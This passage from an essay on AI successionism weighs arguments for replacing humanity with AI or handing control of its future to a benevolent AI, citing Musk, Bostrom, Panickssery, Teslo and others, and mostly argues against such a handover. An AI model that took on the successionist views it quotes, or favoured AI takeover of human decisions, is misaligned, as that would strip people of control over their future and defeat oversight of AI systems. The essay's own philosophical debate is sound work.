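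Musk's view is harder to classify. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that in 2014 he hoped humans were not just a "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", an image Altman later used. By 2025 he thought they increasingly appeared to be one. On 5 October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

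Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026) read Musk's post as a wish for AI that "tramples us all" as it colonises the universe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Musk has accepted human extinction. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reads the post more mildly, as Musk recasting an old warning while remaining concerned about AI safety.

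The post fits either reading, because it doesn't mention what happens to people. In the Arena article, Ginevra Davis notes that a computer does not necessarily delete its bootloader after using it. So humans might survive, but machines would still have succeeded them. Musk's other remarks give some support to the harsher reading. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the interview that Musk did not seem very concerned about human survival as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Mother Jones asked xAI, Musk's AI company, whether successionism was its policy, and got no immediate reply.

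### Whether the machines would feel anything

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Its machines might do research, trade with each other and build cities around other stars, but none of them would enjoy it. If the only minds that matter are those that can feel, such a civilisation would have no value, even if its machines seemed friendly to their makers.

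The objection doesn't assume that humans are special, so it is particularly awkward for successionists. It also seems to be rare in public debate. Koçak and colleagues found only two speakers in their sample of podcast arguments who argued that a world without consciousness would be worthless, while six argued that AI would make humans obsolete and become a successor species.

Faggella can accept the objection, because consciousness is part of what he wants the successor to carry on. The AI researcher who expected the human spirit to survive in training data has more trouble answering it, because a library also preserves human writing without being conscious.

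Successionists usually reply that feeling does not depend on neurons in particular, so a machine that did everything a brain does would also feel what a brain feels. That may be true, but an AI could be extremely intelligent without doing everything a brain does, and scientific theories differ on which features of a brain make it conscious. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious if it broadcasts information widely among its specialised parts, which software could do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, and the theory's proponents argue that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran.

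*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, then checked AI systems against several theories of consciousness. It found no strong candidates among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Asking the machines would not settle whether they are conscious, because a system that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

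Successionists might think the gamble worth taking despite this uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the successors would be conscious, and that their world would then be 1,000 times as valuable as a human one. On average, replacing people would be worth 100 times as much as keeping them, even with a 90 per cent chance of leaving a universe without conscious beings.

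But the same reasoning gives successionists a strong reason to wait. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that for someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing over the whole future, reducing the risk of losing that future by a single percentage point would justify delaying space colonisation by more than 10 million years, because the universe will remain usable for billions. In the example, waiting until people knew how to build machines that were certainly conscious would be better than replacing humanity immediately, unless the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime, perhaps through a nuclear war or a permanent ban, was more than about 90 per cent.

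### Greater minds and greater moral claims

Successionists often infer that machines would matter more than humans because they would be more capable. People do not normally judge each other this way. A brilliant surgeon has no stronger right to life than a patient with a severe intellectual disability. The philosopher Peter Singer, who popularized the word "speciesism", argued that equal suffering deserves equal concern however little the sufferer understands. His argument protects chickens from humans even though humans are more intelligent, so it gives little support to replacing humans with more intelligent machines.

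Successionists can answer that intelligence matters indirectly, because greater minds might have richer experiences. But a successionist who relies on this answer also has to accept giving everything to a "utility monster", a creature the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It gets so much more happiness from any resource than anyone else does that giving it everything would maximise total happiness. Nozick thought this counted against maximising total happiness.

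Machines might also outweigh people by sheer number. *Eigenism* (2026) calls this line of thought "the temptation of replacement". In its example, a billion humans live joyful, fulfilled lives worth 100 units each, for a total of 100 billion. A population of 200 billion AIs whose lives were barely worth living, at 1 unit each, would have twice the total, and so would be better if only the total mattered. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a conclusion of this kind "repugnant", and most people agree, although philosophers have found it hard to avoid.

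*Eigenism* tries to prevent AIs from outweighing humanity by sheer numbers. It counts only "connected" wellbeing, so mass-produced copies add relatively little. In the extreme case where extra copies added nothing, 200 billion copies of one AI would be worth no more than one. But a varied population of AIs with close relationships might still outweigh humanity. The measure also seems to make a hermit's happiness count for less than a sociable person's, which is hard to accept.

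Samuel reports another version of the argument, in which AIs deserve to take over because they could become morally better than people. Hendrycks observes that moral philosophers disagree about which moral code is best, as does the public. If people cannot agree on the standard, they will also disagree about whether a machine has met it.

Someone can accept that machines would matter more than people without accepting that they should replace people. Earth catches so little of the Sun's light that machines spread through the solar system could leave the planet to humans and give up almost none of the light available to them. Campaigners against slavery and for women's rights wanted more people to count morally, not to replace one group with another. While there is room for both humans and machines, the value of machine minds is not a reason to replace humans, so successionists need a different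 one.

### Preferring one's own kind

In *Why I Am Not a Successionist* (2025), the AI researcher Nina Panickssery rejects succession because she prefers her own kind. She does not claim that humans are superior, and she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. But she would not let anyone kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same way about humanity. She would accept very gradual change, as long as each generation gave rise to the next and endorsed it.

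Successionists can reply by comparing a preference for humanity to racists' preference for their own kind. The comparison is unfair while the machines do not exist, because a racist harms people who already have lives and interests, whereas a couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong the child they never have. The comparison becomes much stronger once there are conscious machines, which people might own, copy and delete. A preference for humanity could justify refusing to be replaced by such machines, but not mistreating them.

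Sutton appeals to the point of view of the universe as a standard above preferences like Panickssery's. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that such a point of view exists. In his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he argued that nothing is important or unimportant to the universe, so people who care especially about humans are not mistaken about how much humans matter to it. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that the world would be better without humans, and thought the natural question for anyone tempted to agree would be whose side they were on. Samuel similarly writes that value is always value to someone.

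If attachment is enough to justify favouring humans, it could equally justify someone else in favouring AI. Sutton says that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring, and Hanson thinks AIs already are. Panickssery's argument cannot show that a person who feels closer to a machine than to humanity is mistaken. But affection for machines gives no one the right to hand over a world that also belongs to other people.

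### Who could agree on everyone's behalf

Some people who want humanity to survive would still give up control of its future. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she wrote her November 2026 essay, reports that many people there regard rule by a benevolent AI, which they call "handover", as one of the better outcomes. People would live in comfort but would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

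She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. In practice, only a few laboratories and governments would be able to check. Some AI builders reject the idea altogether. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not be okay with a handover of society to AI.

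A worldwide referendum would be a fairer way to decide, but a handover would be unusually hard on those who voted against it. If all of the world's nearly 6 billion adults voted and two-thirds said yes, almost 2 billion people would lose control of their future against their will.

Such a vote would probably fail today, at least in the United States. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, 63 per cent of American adults surveyed supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI. The questions didn't cover handing over power, and opinions may change as people get used to the technology. But hostility to machines does not seem to fully explain the support for bans, because 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI.

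People not yet born cannot vote on a handover to machines. Every generation makes choices for the next, for example by emigrating or writing a constitution, but later generations can usually move back or amend it. They could not cancel a complete handover, because if they could, people would still hold the highest-level decision and the machines would not have fully succeeded them. One generation would therefore have given up the freedom of all later ones. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people cannot validly sell themselves into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to give it up. Giving up the freedom of one's descendants would be harder still to justify.

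Supporters of AI can answer that refusing to build smarter-than-human AI also binds future generations. Torres quotes Alexander's warning that banning it forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". That would be a serious loss if superintelligence could cure diseases or prevent disasters. But a later generation could repeal the ban if it survived, whereas it could not take power back from machines far stronger than itself.

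A slow succession might never involve a decision that anyone could refuse. People would consent to each app, contract and automated office without consenting to the result, as the islanders' council did with each lease. Someone might say that people accepted the whole arrangement by continuing to live under it, but David Hume answered a similar argument about governments in 1748. He compared a poor man who cannot afford to leave his country to someone carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. People who relied on machines for food and power would be in the same position.

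Acceptance under pressure is not much better. Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", but he also considers succession inevitable. If it is, people can choose only how to feel about it. The builder Teslo quotes at the start of her essay told her that machine rule was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and that it was better than everyone dying. Wang thinks the industry could still take a different path. If he is right, the industry itself is creating the builder's choice between machine rule and death, and people who accept machine rule on those terms have not freely consented to it.
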